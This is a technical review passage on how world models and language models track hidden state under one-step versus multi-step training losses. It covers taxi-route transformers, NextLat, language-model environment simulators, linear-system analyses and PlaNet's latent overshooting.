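Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this failure from compounding error. A model with a 1 percent chance of error per token has about an 87 percent chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. It has still learned nearly the right one-step prediction, so a procedure that checks its output and backtracks might correct its errors. No such procedure can help a model that never learned the first step outward.

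A rollout can also lose information that the model learned to keep, if each step passes only its predicted observation to the next. After the script runs, the correct prediction is an empty reply whether or not the file still exists, so even a perfect prediction contains no record of the deletion.

### What losing the setting costs

Language models train on a loss that can be measured in bits: if the model gave the actual outcome probability p, the loss is −log₂ p. A model that has kept the setting predicts the reply to the read with certainty, at a loss of zero (assuming that it can reproduce the contents). A model that has lost the setting can do no better than give the error message its average probability, 0.1. Its expected loss at that step is

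−0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

This averages 0.0023 bits per step over the 200 steps. If the model always outputs the most likely reply and gets everything else right, it makes one wrong prediction in every ten sessions on average, so 99.95 percent of its predictions are correct.

The setting competes for limited room in the latent state with everything else that could lower the loss. A detail of the screen layout that lowers the loss by only 0.01 bits per step lowers it by 2 bits over the session, more than four times as much as the setting does. Training that favors whatever lowers the loss most will therefore keep the layout detail over the setting. The setting may matter more to the agent, since a plan that depends on the file fails in one session out of ten.

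### What training on several steps changes

A multi-step loss doesn't by itself give the distant read more weight. If training uses windows of K steps, every step, including the read, is a target K times, apart from a few at the ends of the session. The read is therefore still one target in 200, and losing the setting still adds 0.0023 bits to the average loss.

Multi-step training changes the model's input. In the session with the directory listing at step 50 and the read at step 120, a model without the setting loses 0.469 bits at the listing under teacher forcing and nothing at the read, because the true listing has already revealed the answer. In a rollout from the start of the session, the model never receives the true listing, so it loses 0.469 bits at each of the two steps. If ten steps depended on the file, teacher forcing would still penalize the lost setting only once, while the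 rollout would penalize it ten times, for a total of 4.69 bits. The lost setting's share of the loss rises only because the model no longer has true observations to use in place of memory.

The rollout also has to cover the gap between the script and the read. An eight-step window that ends at the read begins long after the script has run. Training on that window can teach the model to keep the setting only if the starting latent state comes from an encoder that has processed the earlier history.

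Direct prediction also shortens the path that the error signal travels back, because the opening line is in the starting observation and the script is in the list of actions. Like direct prediction, a latent rollout loss removes the intermediate observations, but the error signal still has to travel the long path.

### Taxi rides without a map

Vafa and colleagues describe a real model that makes excellent one-step predictions but tracks hidden state poorly. They took the pick-up and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contains the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions, one per turn. It doesn't include the taxi's position after the start, which can be worked out only from the origin and all the turns so far. Driving a block north changes the position but may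 leave the same turns legal at the next corner.

The researchers trained transformers from scratch to predict the next token on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered distances, and random walks. The results were excellent by the usual standards. The top prediction was a legal turn almost 100 percent of the time, and 96 to 99 percent of complete routes were valid. A linear classifier could identify the current intersection from the network's activations in 91 to 99 percent of examples.

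Two further tests gave different results. The first, a *compression* test, checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The model trained on shortest paths scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The second test used pairs of routes that lead to different states, and measured what share the model could identify of the continuations that are legal after only one of the two. The shortest-path model scored 0.20 and the random-walk model 1.00.

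These scores suggest that the two models have different faults. The shortest-path model often treats different positions as if they were the same, which is the failure that matters for hidden events. The random-walk model doesn't confuse positions this way, but its predictions at a corner also depend on how the taxi got there. Even in the shortest-path model, the classifier identified the position 91 percent of the time, so the network held much of the information but used it poorly in its predictions.

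The researchers also rebuilt a street map from each model's routes. The maps contained streets with physically impossible orientations and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. To check whether a few errors could explain this, they corrupted routes from the true map at the random-walk model's error rate. The map rebuilt from those routes was much closer to the real one.

The faults led to invalid routes when the researchers forced detours by replacing the model's turn with a random legal one. When each turn had a 1 percent chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99 to 69 percent, and with a 10 percent chance, it fell to 8 percent. The random-walk model still produced 97 percent valid routes when half of its turns were replaced, and 74 percent when three quarters were. Its training routes probably covered so many unusual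 places that tracking its position helped it predict legal turns, whereas a model trained only on shortest paths can often predict them without doing so.

### Predicting the next latent state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, kept the transformer and the next-token loss and added a loss on the latent state. Their method, NextLat, uses the final layer's output after t tokens as the latent state z_t. A small extra network predicts z_{t+1} from z_t and the actual next token. During training, this network runs for several steps on its own output, and the loss penalizes the distance to the true latent state at each step. A further term penalizes differences between the next-token probabilities given by the predicted and true latent states. The researchers discard the extra network after training, and the transformer runs as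 usual.

On the taxi data, the tokens fed in along the way are turns, which are actions, so this is a latent rollout loss. On ordinary text, the tokens fed in include the true next words, which can reveal a fact as the directory listing did.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token predictions and the latent transitions are both exact, z_t must be a belief state. z_t gives the probabilities of the next token. Once that token is known, z_t also gives z_{t+1}, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on. Everything the history implies about the future must therefore be in z_t. In the terminal session, the latent state just before the reply must contain the setting, or the model could not predict the error message. The latent state one step earlier must contain it too, because the extra network computes the later state from the earlier one. The same argument applies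 to each earlier state, back to the opening line. Ordinary next-token training doesn't require this, because attention can look up the opening line when it is needed.

The proof works with one latent step as well as with eight. The latent state must contain the fact because each latent state must be computable from the one before, and longer rollouts only add a richer training signal. But the proof assumes exact predictions, and real training may still fail to learn a fact worth only 0.0023 bits per step.

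For the taxi test, Teoh and colleagues trained on the random walks for six passes, because they found that the single pass used in the 2024 study was not enough. The extra training alone raised the ordinary transformer's compression score from 0.50 to 0.65, so some of the incoherence that Vafa and colleagues found came from stopping training early. NextLat, with a horizon of eight, raised the score to 0.71 and made the latent states more compact, with an effective dimension of 53 compared with the ordinary transformer's 160. Its rebuilt map still contained a few false streets, most of them local.

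NextLat did much better on the graph puzzle of Bachmann and Nagarajan, where it solved close to 100 percent of new graphs in all three layouts tested. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it solved 54.2 percent of problems with a horizon of one, compared with 33.1 percent for ordinary next-token training and 39.2 percent for a rival method that predicts several tokens ahead. At a horizon of eight, the rival method nearly matched NextLat, solving 57.3 percent to NextLat's 57.8. Predicting one latent state ahead therefore did nearly as well as predicting many tokens ahead. NextLat slowed training by only about an eighth at a horizon of one, and by about half at eight.

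### Illegal shortcuts

The rival method, *multi-token prediction*, trains a transformer to predict the next K tokens at once, using a small extra layer for each token after the first. When the model predicts a later token, it isn't given the true tokens in between, so it can't use them instead of its memory. But the loss does not measure whether the model's route to the distant token is possible.

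Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show the problem with two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. A small linear model trained on single steps learned exactly those steps. When they added a loss on the token two steps ahead, the model also strengthened the step A → D, which never occurs in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so a loss that rewards reaching E from A strengthens both A → C and A → D.

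The effect also appeared in transformers trained on route-finding in graphs of 100 nodes. On a random graph, the probability given to a particular kind of illegal shortcut rose from 0.000027 with next-token training to 0.000104 with four-token prediction, a loss meant to improve long-range prediction. The total probability on legal next steps fell from 0.995 to 0.985, which makes compounding error worse. If the model sampled its steps independently from these probabilities, a 20-step route would stay legal about 90 percent of the time with next-token training and 74 percent with four-token prediction.

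Their remedy is to anchor the predicted latent states. After the transformer has read the true intermediate tokens, its latent state reflects a legal path, and an added loss pulls the multi-step prediction towards that state. Another term pulls the prediction towards the input vector of the target token. Anchoring raised the four-token model's probability on legal steps to 0.990, which is still below the next-token model's.

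The table shows the Manhattan results. Compression is scored out of 1, and the last column gives the share of valid routes under random detours. That column is not comparable between the random-walk and shortest-path models, because the former faced a detour at 75 percent of turns and the latter at 1 percent.

| Study and training routes | Training loss | Compression | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
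| Vafa and colleagues, random walks | next token | 0.50 | 74% |
| Teoh and colleagues, random walks | next token | 0.65 | 85% |
| same | eight tokens | 0.64 | 95% |
| same | next token + next latent (NextLat) | 0.71 | 95% |
| Vafa and colleagues, shortest paths | next token | 0.10 | 69% |
| Zhong and colleagues, shortest paths | next token | 0.11 | 69% |
| same | eight tokens | 0.11 | 72% |
| same | eight tokens, anchored | 0.14 | 73% |

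The choice of routes made more difference than the choice of loss. After 30 passes over the shortest paths, Zhong and colleagues' next-token model still scored 0.11, while the random-walk models in the table scored at least 0.50. (Teoh and colleagues also tested a related method, joint multi-token prediction, on random walks. It scored only 0.32, though well above every shortest-path model.) A loss can hardly train a model to track its position if position seldom matters in the data. On the shortest paths, multi-token prediction also made the model less accurate at distinguishing routes that led to different states. Only 29 percent of the differences the eight-token model drew between such routes were correct, compared with 36 percent for the next-token model, and anchoring did not reverse this drop at a horizon of eight.

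The theory of Zhong and colleagues suggests why. Under their simplified model of training, multi-token prediction draws together the latent states of histories that share a token a few steps ahead. This is desirable for two routes to the same corner but could be harmful for the terminal session. If the horizon is eight tokens and the read is 100 steps away, sessions with the setting on and off have the same next eight tokens, so the loss would draw their latent states together when they need to stay apart. Similarly, Teoh and colleagues conclude that joint multi-token prediction is sure to learn a belief state only if its horizon is at least as long as the observations take to reveal the state.

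### Language models as environments

Some researchers now use language models to simulate software environments. An agent issues a command, and the language model writes the reply that a real terminal, website or phone would have given. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two such models on more than ten million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment. Each model receives the entire history and the latest action and learns to predict the next observation, so the chain-rule argument applies to it as long as the history fits in the input.

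But the training signal has the same weakness as the 0.0023 bits. For the main training split, Zuo and colleagues pick one random turn from each recorded session as the target and give the model the true history before it. In an early training stage, they also discount turns whose reply mostly repeats the command, keeping as little as 5 percent of the tokens in the loss. These probably include silent deletions, where the terminal shows little beyond the typed command. Discounting a deletion does little harm, since the model has nothing to learn from the reply and the turn stays in the history for later predictions. I find another filter more worrying. In environments with a graphical interface, they remove turns after which the screen has not changed, usually because the system was slow to respond, so that the model does not learn to copy the previous screen. An action whose effect shows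 only later also leaves the screen unchanged, so this filter would remove it too.

Zuo and colleagues' benchmark also tests single predictions from a true history, and the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. They then trained agents inside the simulated environments. For agents that use software tools, training in plain simulation slightly lowered the success rate on Tool Decathlon, a set of tasks across 32 applications, from 32.4 to 31.5 percent. The rate rose to 36.1 percent when the simulator was also given a written summary of the hidden state, such as database contents and permissions, and instructions on how to respond. The gain can't be credited to the hidden state alone, because the instructions also had the simulator introduce deliberate errors to expose the agent's weaknesses. They nevertheless call state the bottleneck of the method.

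Long and colleagues tested whole sessions by having an agent solve household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game, with a language model simulating the game. They then replayed the same actions in the real game. The agent succeeded 97 percent of the time in the simulation, but only 3 percent of the same action sequences worked in the replay. When the agent played the real game directly, it solved 93 percent of the tasks. The researchers' own system, Trace2Env, keeps a separate record of the current state, proposes changes to it after each action and checks them against rules drawn from recorded sessions. With Trace2Env, the agent succeeded 88 percent of the time in simulation and 85 percent in the replay. On a science game, 45 percent of replays succeeded with the plain language model and 60 percent with Trace2Env.

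The gap between 97 and 3 percent shows how little success inside a simulation can mean, but forgetting is probably not the main cause. In the case Long and colleagues describe in detail, the agent used a command that the real game doesn't accept, and the language model replied as if it had worked. Everything after that was consistent with a false state. Trace2Env could learn which commands work from 40 recorded sessions, while the plain language model had none. A separate test on predicting single replies in seven other environments also suggests that missing knowledge matters more than forgetting. State tracking alone raised the average score from 69.5 to 70.8, the recorded knowledge alone, supplied as plain text, raised it to 74.4, and the two together raised it to 75.9. However, state tracking should matter least for single replies, and the researchers did not run this comparison on whole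 sessions.

Another response is to change what the model has to predict. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that the next observation contains only what the environment reveals at that step. In their method, the agent writes down its beliefs about the environment and what information it needs before acting. A search through other recorded sessions finds relevant evidence, and a second language model turns that evidence into a training target. Agents that trained on these targets before practising in ALFWorld succeeded in 83.1 percent of tasks, compared with 76.8 percent for agents first trained to predict the next observation and 74.0 percent for agents with neither kind of training. These figures are for the smaller of two models, and the gap was narrower for the larger one. The advantage over next-observation training was greatest, at 11 points,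 on tasks such as cooling an object before putting it away, and smallest or negative on picking things up. This fits the idea that predicting the next observation is a poor way to learn about lasting changes, but these agents choose actions and do not simulate the game, so the result is indirect evidence about world models. A more direct approach is to have the model write out and update its latent state as text. When Wang and colleagues tried this in one text game, the model kept track of an oven through several failed actions.

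## Small systems with exact answers: noise, missing state and when multi-step training helps

When a simulated household task goes wrong, the model may have lacked a rule, lost a fact or built on an early mistake, and it is rarely possible to tell which from a large experiment. Systems with one or two variables are easier to diagnose because we can calculate the best possible prediction at every horizon from their equations, and so work out how much of the model's error was avoidable.

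### Noise that no training removes

Wang and colleagues, who proved that teacher-forced error is the same at every horizon, checked their theorems on systems of this kind. The simplest is a single number that shrinks by a tenth at each step and then receives a random push:

x_{t+1} = 0.9·x_t + ε_{t+1}

Each push ε has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of everything before it. The best prediction of the next value is therefore 0.9·x_t. It misses by exactly ε, so its mean squared error is 1. Two steps ahead, the true value is

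x_{t+2} = 0.81·x_t + 0.9·ε_{t+1} + ε_{t+2}

The best prediction is now 0.81·x_t, and the variances of the two pushes add up to 0.81 + 1 = 1.81. Each further step adds a fresh push and shrinks the older ones, so the error after K steps is

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … + 0.9^(2(K−1)) = (1 − 0.9^(2K)) / (1 − 0.9²)

For K = 16 the sum is 5.08. As K grows it approaches 5.26, the long-run variance of x, so at 16 steps the best prediction is hardly better than always guessing zero. The sum resembles the Lipschitz bound for the simulated robots, but that bound multiplied the model's one-step error, whereas here the error grows even when the coefficient is exactly right.

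Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficient with a one-step loss and got 0.9001. When they instead rolled the model out for eight steps and penalized the error at each one, they got 0.8930. The formula column uses 0.998, the variance of the pushes in their sample.

| Steps ahead | Formula | One-step loss | Eight-step loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 1.807 | 1.813 | 1.813 |
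| 4 | 2.992 | 3.007 | 3.009 |
| 8 | 4.280 | 4.298 | 4.300 |
| 16 | 5.073 | 5.100 | 5.101 |

The longer loss did not help at any horizon, and it could not have, because the error consists of pushes that happened after the model made its prediction.

So the training is not at fault, but a model that outputs only the mean leaves something out. Starting from 0, it predicts 0 at every later step. The real value after 16 steps has a standard deviation of 2.25 and is above 3 about 9 percent of the time, which matters a great deal if 3 is the edge of a cliff. A model can represent that risk by *sampling*, which means drawing a new random push at each step of the rollout. One-step training already provides the two numbers needed, the coefficient and the variance of the leftover errors. (Squared error doesn't give the shape of the noise, so this works only if the pushes follow a normal distribution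 or the model learns their shape in some other way.)

At 16 steps, the squared error of a single sampled rollout averages about 10.2, twice that of the mean prediction, because the sample and the real process each have their own random pushes. A benchmark that scores single rollouts by squared error will therefore favour a model that leaves out the randomness.

### Averages that don't compose

In a linear system, a rollout of the mean at least gives the correct mean at every horizon. That can fail as soon as the transition is curved. Wang and colleagues use the process

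z_{t+1} = z_t² + ε_{t+1}

with the same kind of push. The correct one-step mean is f(z) = z². From a starting value of 0, a rollout gives f(0) = 0 and then f(f(0)) = 0. But the real next value is ε, which is hardly ever 0, and the value after that is ε² plus another push. The average of ε² is 1, so the true two-step mean is 1. A next value of 1 and a next value of −1 both lead to about 1, and the rollout has replaced the pair with their average before squaring.

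A longer loss can't fix this while the model remains a single deterministic function. Any function that is right one step ahead must map 0 to 0, so it also predicts 0 two steps ahead. Training on the second step can improve that prediction only by making the one-step prediction worse. A direct predictor with a separate function for two steps could output 1. A one-step model that samples can get 1 too, by drawing many values of ε, squaring each and averaging. It also gives the spread of outcomes. The gap in this example equals the variance of the next value, so it would be small in a nearly noiseless system.

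### One coordinate of a rotation

In both of these systems the model receives the whole state. Wang and colleagues' other main example hides half of it. A point moves around a circle by a fixed angle θ at each step, and the model receives only its horizontal coordinate y. The vertical coordinate w is hidden state. The next reading depends on both:

y_{t+1} = cos θ · y_t − sin θ · w_t

No function of the current reading alone can always predict the next one. With θ = 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees), a circle of radius 1 and a reading of 0.6, the point may be in the upper half of the circle, at w = 0.8, or in the lower half, at w = −0.8. The next reading is 0.24 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. A function has only one output for the input 0.6, so it must be wrong in at least one case, whatever its size, training data or loss.

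Two readings are enough. The same equation, written for the previous step and rearranged, gives the hidden coordinate:

w_{t−1} = (cos θ · y_{t−1} − y_t) / sin θ

With both coordinates at time t−1, rotating the point gives every later reading. For the next reading the algebra reduces to

y_{t+1} = 2 cos θ · y_t − y_{t−1}

If the reading before 0.6 was 0.86, the next is 0.24, and if it was 0.24, the next is 0.86. The proof works only if sin θ is not zero. If the point made exactly half a turn at every step, each reading would be the negative of the last, and w could not be worked out from any number of readings, but it would never affect a reading either.

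Wang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the motion and the readings. Two noisy readings no longer determine the position exactly, so a longer window helps by averaging out the noise. They trained small networks that took either one observation or the last eight as input, then rolled the networks out on their own predictions. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Input and loss | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
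|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, one-step loss | 0.165 | 0.572 | 1.670 | 2.268 | 0.778 |
| Eight readings, one-step loss | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.056 |
| Eight readings, rollout loss | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.053 |

The error of the one-reading network peaks at 8 steps and then falls because the point rotates, making a full turn every 2π/0.4, or about 15.7, steps. Compounding would not explain this fall. With one reading, the network's best prediction for the next step is about 92 percent of the current value. After eight such steps, its forecast is about half the starting value, with the same sign. But the point has made half a turn by then, so the true reading is close to minus the starting value. After 16 steps, the forecast has shrunk to about a quarter of the starting value, but the error is smaller because the point is almost back where it started.

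Testing at sixteen steps therefore makes any model look better than it is. Repeating the current reading would give an error of about 0.06 there, about the same as the eight-reading network. The comparison at eight steps is much more informative, and there the window reduces the error by a factor of 75.

An error of 0.056 leaves very little for a longer loss to improve. A rotation neither shrinks nor amplifies noise, so the pushes add up. Even a perfect model that started from the exact position would have an error of 0.0425 at 16 steps, from the 16 pushes and the noise in the final reading. The rollout loss lowered the error by 0.003 at 16 steps and raised it by 0.005 at one step. Those figures come from a single training run, so I would not read much into the difference between the two losses. The effect of the window was far larger and appeared again in two further runs.

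### How much data each kind of model needs

*Learning with Imperfect Models* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to predict a linear system from a limited record. One fits a one-step model and rolls it out, and the other fits a direct predictor for each horizon. Somalwar and colleagues (2026) added a one-step model trained on a multi-step loss. The systems are stable and noisy, and every model receives only the latest reading and the list of future inputs.

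If the reading shows the whole state, all three kinds of model converge to the truth, and the excess error above the unavoidable noise shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations. The ranking reported with the simulated robots concerns how large that excess is. For a single number without inputs, the 2026 formulas simplify to something that can be computed by hand. If c is the coefficient and the pushes have variance 1, the excess at horizon K is about

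one-step model: K² · c^(2(K−1)) / N

direct predictor: (1 + 3c² + 5c⁴ + … + (2K−1) · c^(2(K−1))) / N

For the process with coefficient 0.9, the excess error at 16 steps is 10.9/N for the iterated one-step predictor and 42.6/N for the direct predictor, so the direct predictor needs about four times as much data for the same accuracy. With a thousand observations, these excesses are only 0.011 and 0.043, on top of an unavoidable error of 5.08, so the difference is hard to notice unless data are very scarce.

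The gap also depends on how quickly the influence of past states decays. At c = 0.99, the direct predictor's excess is only about a tenth larger, and the gap closes as c approaches 1. In systems with several variables, the gap remains if any eigenvalue stays below 1.

The one-step model does better because each of its training targets contains only one random push, while a 16-step target contains sixteen. For normally distributed noise, in the limit of plentiful data, one-step least squares reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have, so a longer loss cannot do better. Simulations of a two-variable system at a horizon of five steps, averaged over 2,500 datasets, matched the predicted values and ranking.

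### A hidden variable reverses the ranking

The ranking reverses when observations are noisy or leave out part of the state. Some error then remains no matter how much data there is. The direct predictor has the least remaining error, followed by the one-step model trained with a multi-step loss, and then the one-step model trained with a one-step loss.

A rolled-out one-step model is a list of matrices, one for each horizon, that are successive powers of the first. A direct predictor can use any list of matrices, including these, so its best list can't be worse than the best list of powers. Training a one-step model on the multi-step error picks the best list of powers, while training it on the one-step error usually picks a worse one.

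An example from both papers shows how bad that choice can be. There are two variables, each of which keeps 90 percent of its value from one step to the next, and the second also feeds into the first. The model receives only a noisy reading of the first. The best one-step coefficient is 0.99 rather than 0.9, because a high reading usually comes with a high value of the hidden variable, which raises the next reading too. This effect fades over the following steps, but a rolled-out model keeps multiplying by 0.99. From a reading of 10, it predicts 8.0 after 20 steps, while the true average is 3.7. By then, its squared error is larger than that of always predicting zero.

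Somalwar and colleagues also used the predictors for control, which the robot experiments with DPWM did not do. A controller planned 20 steps ahead with each model and applied the first action of each plan. When part of the state was hidden and the system's slowest variable had a decay factor of 0.75, only the controller using the direct predictor kept the system stable. With faster decay, at a factor of 0.6, all three models gave stable control, though the one-step model needed more data.

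With the full state visible, the one-step model beat the model trained on a multi-step loss in both prediction and control. But the direct predictor, which had the worst predictions, also beat the multi-step-trained model in control. Prediction error is evidently an imperfect guide to how well a controller will work, even in a system with two variables.

### A better state or a longer loss?

Wang and colleagues conclude that a rollout loss does not repair missing state, while Somalwar and colleagues find that direct multi-step predictors beat one-step models when state is missing. Both are right, because they varied different things. Wang and colleagues increased the input from one reading to eight, whereas Somalwar and colleagues gave every model one reading and changed how it predicted.

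The table below compares a rolled-out one-step model and a direct predictor, each given one reading, with a model given many readings. Neither experiment made this comparison, but the equations of the two examples allow it. For the rotation, the first and last columns are Wang and colleagues' measurements, and the rest of the table is calculated. The rows for the two-variable system give the error as a share of the reading's variance, so 1 means no better than guessing the average. In those rows, the last column assumes the ideal use of all past readings.

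| System and horizon | One reading, rolled out | One reading, direct | Many readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 4 steps | 1.67 | 1.06 | 0.02 |
| Rotation, 8 steps | 2.27 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Rotation, 16 steps | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Two variables, 5 steps | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Two variables, 10 steps | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Two variables, 20 steps | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

At eight steps on the rotation, direct prediction removes nearly all of the error without any memory, because half a turn reverses the sign of the reading and a direct predictor can learn that. It fails at four steps, because the point has made a quarter turn and its reading now comes almost entirely from the old hidden coordinate, which can't be inferred from one reading. Direct prediction stops a model from extrapolating a wrong rule, but it can't supply information that the input lacks, whereas a better state can.

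In the two-variable system the gains are smaller and come at different horizons. At five steps, only the extra readings help. By 20 steps, noise has removed most of the benefit the extra readings could add, and direct prediction gets most of the available improvement.

More readings also make a step-by-step model more flexible. A linear one-step model with a single reading predicts two steps ahead by multiplying that reading by the square of its coefficient. The square can't be negative, so the model can't represent a reading that changes sign over two steps. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) proves that two readings remove this restriction at a horizon of two. For any direct linear predictor, some one-step model matches it when applied twice, though training with a one-step loss won't necessarily find that model. In the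 paper's simulations, process noise tended to favour step-by-step prediction, while measurement noise favoured direct prediction. That fits the results above, since a noisy measurement is another kind of incomplete state.

These results do not settle the case of hidden events. The hidden coordinate of the rotation affects the next reading, so a one-step loss immediately rewards a network for using older readings, whereas the deleted file in the terminal session affects no output until an agent asks for it. Wang and colleagues also gave their network a long enough window, so it did not have to learn what to keep. The rotation experiment shows that a one-step loss can be enough when the input contains the state and the next observation depends on it.

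### From two variables to a neural network

The theorems also assume that training finds the best model of its kind. *Forecasting* (2020), a literature review, treats the choice between step-by-step and direct prediction as an empirical question, and the evidence for neural networks is mixed.

Somalwar and colleagues tested one nonlinear system and found the same two rankings as before. However, they fitted linear models and, in the fully visible case, supplied the one nonlinear term as an extra input. Green and colleagues trained a neural network on a standard recorded dataset, using 50 past readings to predict two steps ahead. The step-by-step version had a lower average error than the direct one, but its results varied more between training runs. The network's hidden layer had only two units, chosen to limit its capacity, so a larger network might behave differently.

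*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) compares losses on 18 simulated systems whose state was fully visible, 13 of them chaotic. Every multi-step loss that trained stably did better overall than the one-step loss, which seems to contradict the linear theory. But some of these multi-step losses use teacher forcing and only add up one-step errors along a stretch of recorded data. One of the strongest was of this kind, and it replaced the usual likelihood with a score that penalizes large misses less severely. Part of the gain therefore came from the scoring rule and from how training grouped the data, rather than from training on the model's own outputs. A rollout loss with the usual likelihood failed on all the chaotic systems because its gradients became infinite or undefined.

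Training a model on its own outputs helped much more on recordings from a real robot, a balancing unicycle. The standard one-step loss gave a median squared error of 0.005 at one step, half that of the best rollout-trained model. At 100 steps, the median distance from the true final state was 0.371 for the one-step loss and 0.021 for the rollout-trained model, which had trained on 40-step rollouts and stayed accurate for up to 700 steps. The cause of this improvement is unclear. Brunzema and colleagues note that the recordings probably violate the assumption that the current reading contains the whole state. Rollout training may therefore have helped because the readings lack part of the state, as in the linear theory, or because the network can't fit every transition equally well.

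Multi-step training can also fail for the reason behind the quadratic example. *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion* (2026) describes a network that forecasts fluid flow by sampling. Training it on its own rollouts took about three times as long, brought little or no gain, and made the first few steps less accurate. During this training the network received its own *mean* predictions as input, but in use it receives full samples. It cannot distinguish a mean from a true state, so the researchers suspect that learning to continue from means worsened its ordinary one-step predictions.

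## PlaNet and MuZero: the first long predictions in latent space

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a model on several steps of its own latent predictions. The researchers built the idea into an agent called PlaNet, but found that their best model did slightly better without it. A year later, MuZero trained a model on five latent steps at a time, without training it to predict images.

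PlaNet controls simulated robots from images of 64 × 64 pixels. Before each action it searches for a plan in ten rounds. In each round it predicts the rewards of 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, then draws new sequences around the best 100. It takes the first action of the resulting plan, receives a new image and plans again. Each decision needs 120,000 predicted transitions. Decoding an image for every one would be far too slow, so PlaNet plans entirely in latent space and uses its decoder only in training.

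### A latent state in two parts

PlaNet's model is a *recurrent state-space model*, or RSSM. Its latent state has a deterministic part h_t, a vector of 200 numbers (not a history, as h was earlier), and a random part z_t, a vector of 30 numbers:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

predicted: z_t ~ p(z_t | h_t)

inferred: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, o_t)

The recurrent network f updates h_t from the previous latent state and action. The model then has two ways to get z_t. If an image o_t has arrived, the encoder q infers z_t from h_t and the image. In a rollout there is no image, so the model draws z_t from its own prediction p. (Researchers call the predicted distribution the *prior* and the inferred one the *posterior*.)

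The random and deterministic parts of the latent state each do something the other does badly. If the whole state were random, the fact that a file is gone would have to survive a new random draw at every step. The network could in theory store that fact in a number with zero randomness, but training may not find that solution. A purely deterministic state can copy the fact forward, but it can't represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes.

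Hafner and colleagues compared the RSSM with a purely stochastic and a purely deterministic model on six tasks, and both parts of the RSSM mattered on all of them. Without the stochastic part, the agent did not learn at all. They suggest this is because the tasks look random to the agent, since the first images don't show the full state, or because noise makes the planner prefer plans with a safety margin.

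In one task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the cart can leave the camera's view, so the agent has to remember where it is. PlaNet scored 821 on this task after 1,000 episodes. The same planner scored 850 when it used the real simulator instead of a learned model.

### What the one-step loss trains

Leaving out rewards, the training loss at step t is

−ln p(o_t | h_t, z_t) + KL[ q(z_t | h_t, o_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) ]

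The first term is the decoder's error in reconstructing the image from the inferred state. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the inferred distribution is from the predicted one. Suppose that one number in z_t tracks the position of a joint. The model infers a position of 0.6 with the image and predicts 0.5 without it, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence is then 0.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Widening the prediction to a standard deviation of 0.14 would reduce the divergence to 0.35, so the loss favors predictions whose uncertainty matches their typical error. Minimizing the divergence also trains the model to infer states that are easier to predict.

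This is teacher forcing in latent space. The prediction for step 10 starts from a z₉ that the encoder inferred with the ninth image, and the prediction for step 11 starts from a z₁₀ inferred with the tenth. The error signal therefore passes through only one random transition before it reaches an inferred state, whereas the planner relies on chains of 12 predicted states.

The deterministic part, h, is better able to learn to retain facts because PlaNet trains on sequences of 50 steps and gradients can flow back through h along the whole sequence. Even the one-step loss can therefore teach h to retain a fact, but it does not train the model to do so when no images arrive.

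Hafner and colleagues note that when capacity is limited, the model that predicts best one step ahead is generally not the one that predicts best twelve steps ahead. Perfect one-step predictions would avoid this problem.

### Latent overshooting, term by term

*Latent overshooting* keeps the reconstruction term and replaces the single divergence with an average over predictions made from different distances:

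−ln p(o_t | z_t) + (1/D) · Σ_d β_d · KL[ q_t ‖ p_t^(d) ],  d = 1, …, D

Here q_t is the inferred distribution at step t, and p_t^(d) is the prediction for step t that starts from the state inferred at step t−d. For example, with D = 3, the loss at step 10 compares three predictions with the same q₁₀. For d = 1, the model predicts step 10 directly from the state inferred at step 9, which gives the ordinary one-step loss. For d = 2, it starts from the state inferred at step 8, samples its prediction for step 9, and predicts step 10 from that sample. For d = 3, it starts from the state inferred at step 7 and samples its predictions for steps 8 and 9 before predicting step 10. The weights β_d set how much the long predictions count relative to the short ones.

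The decoder still produces only one image per step. An earlier method, observation overshooting, decodes all D predictions and compares each with the real image, which usually takes too much computation. Latent overshooting is a latent rollout loss whose target is a distribution instead of a single vector.

For d greater than 1, the loss adjusts the predictions towards the inferred states but not the reverse, which keeps the encoder from lowering the loss by storing less. But this also limits how much overshooting can help with hidden events, because its targets contain only what the encoder already stores. If the encoder drops the opening line of the terminal session, a prediction 12 steps ahead can match its target perfectly without that line until the agent reads the file.

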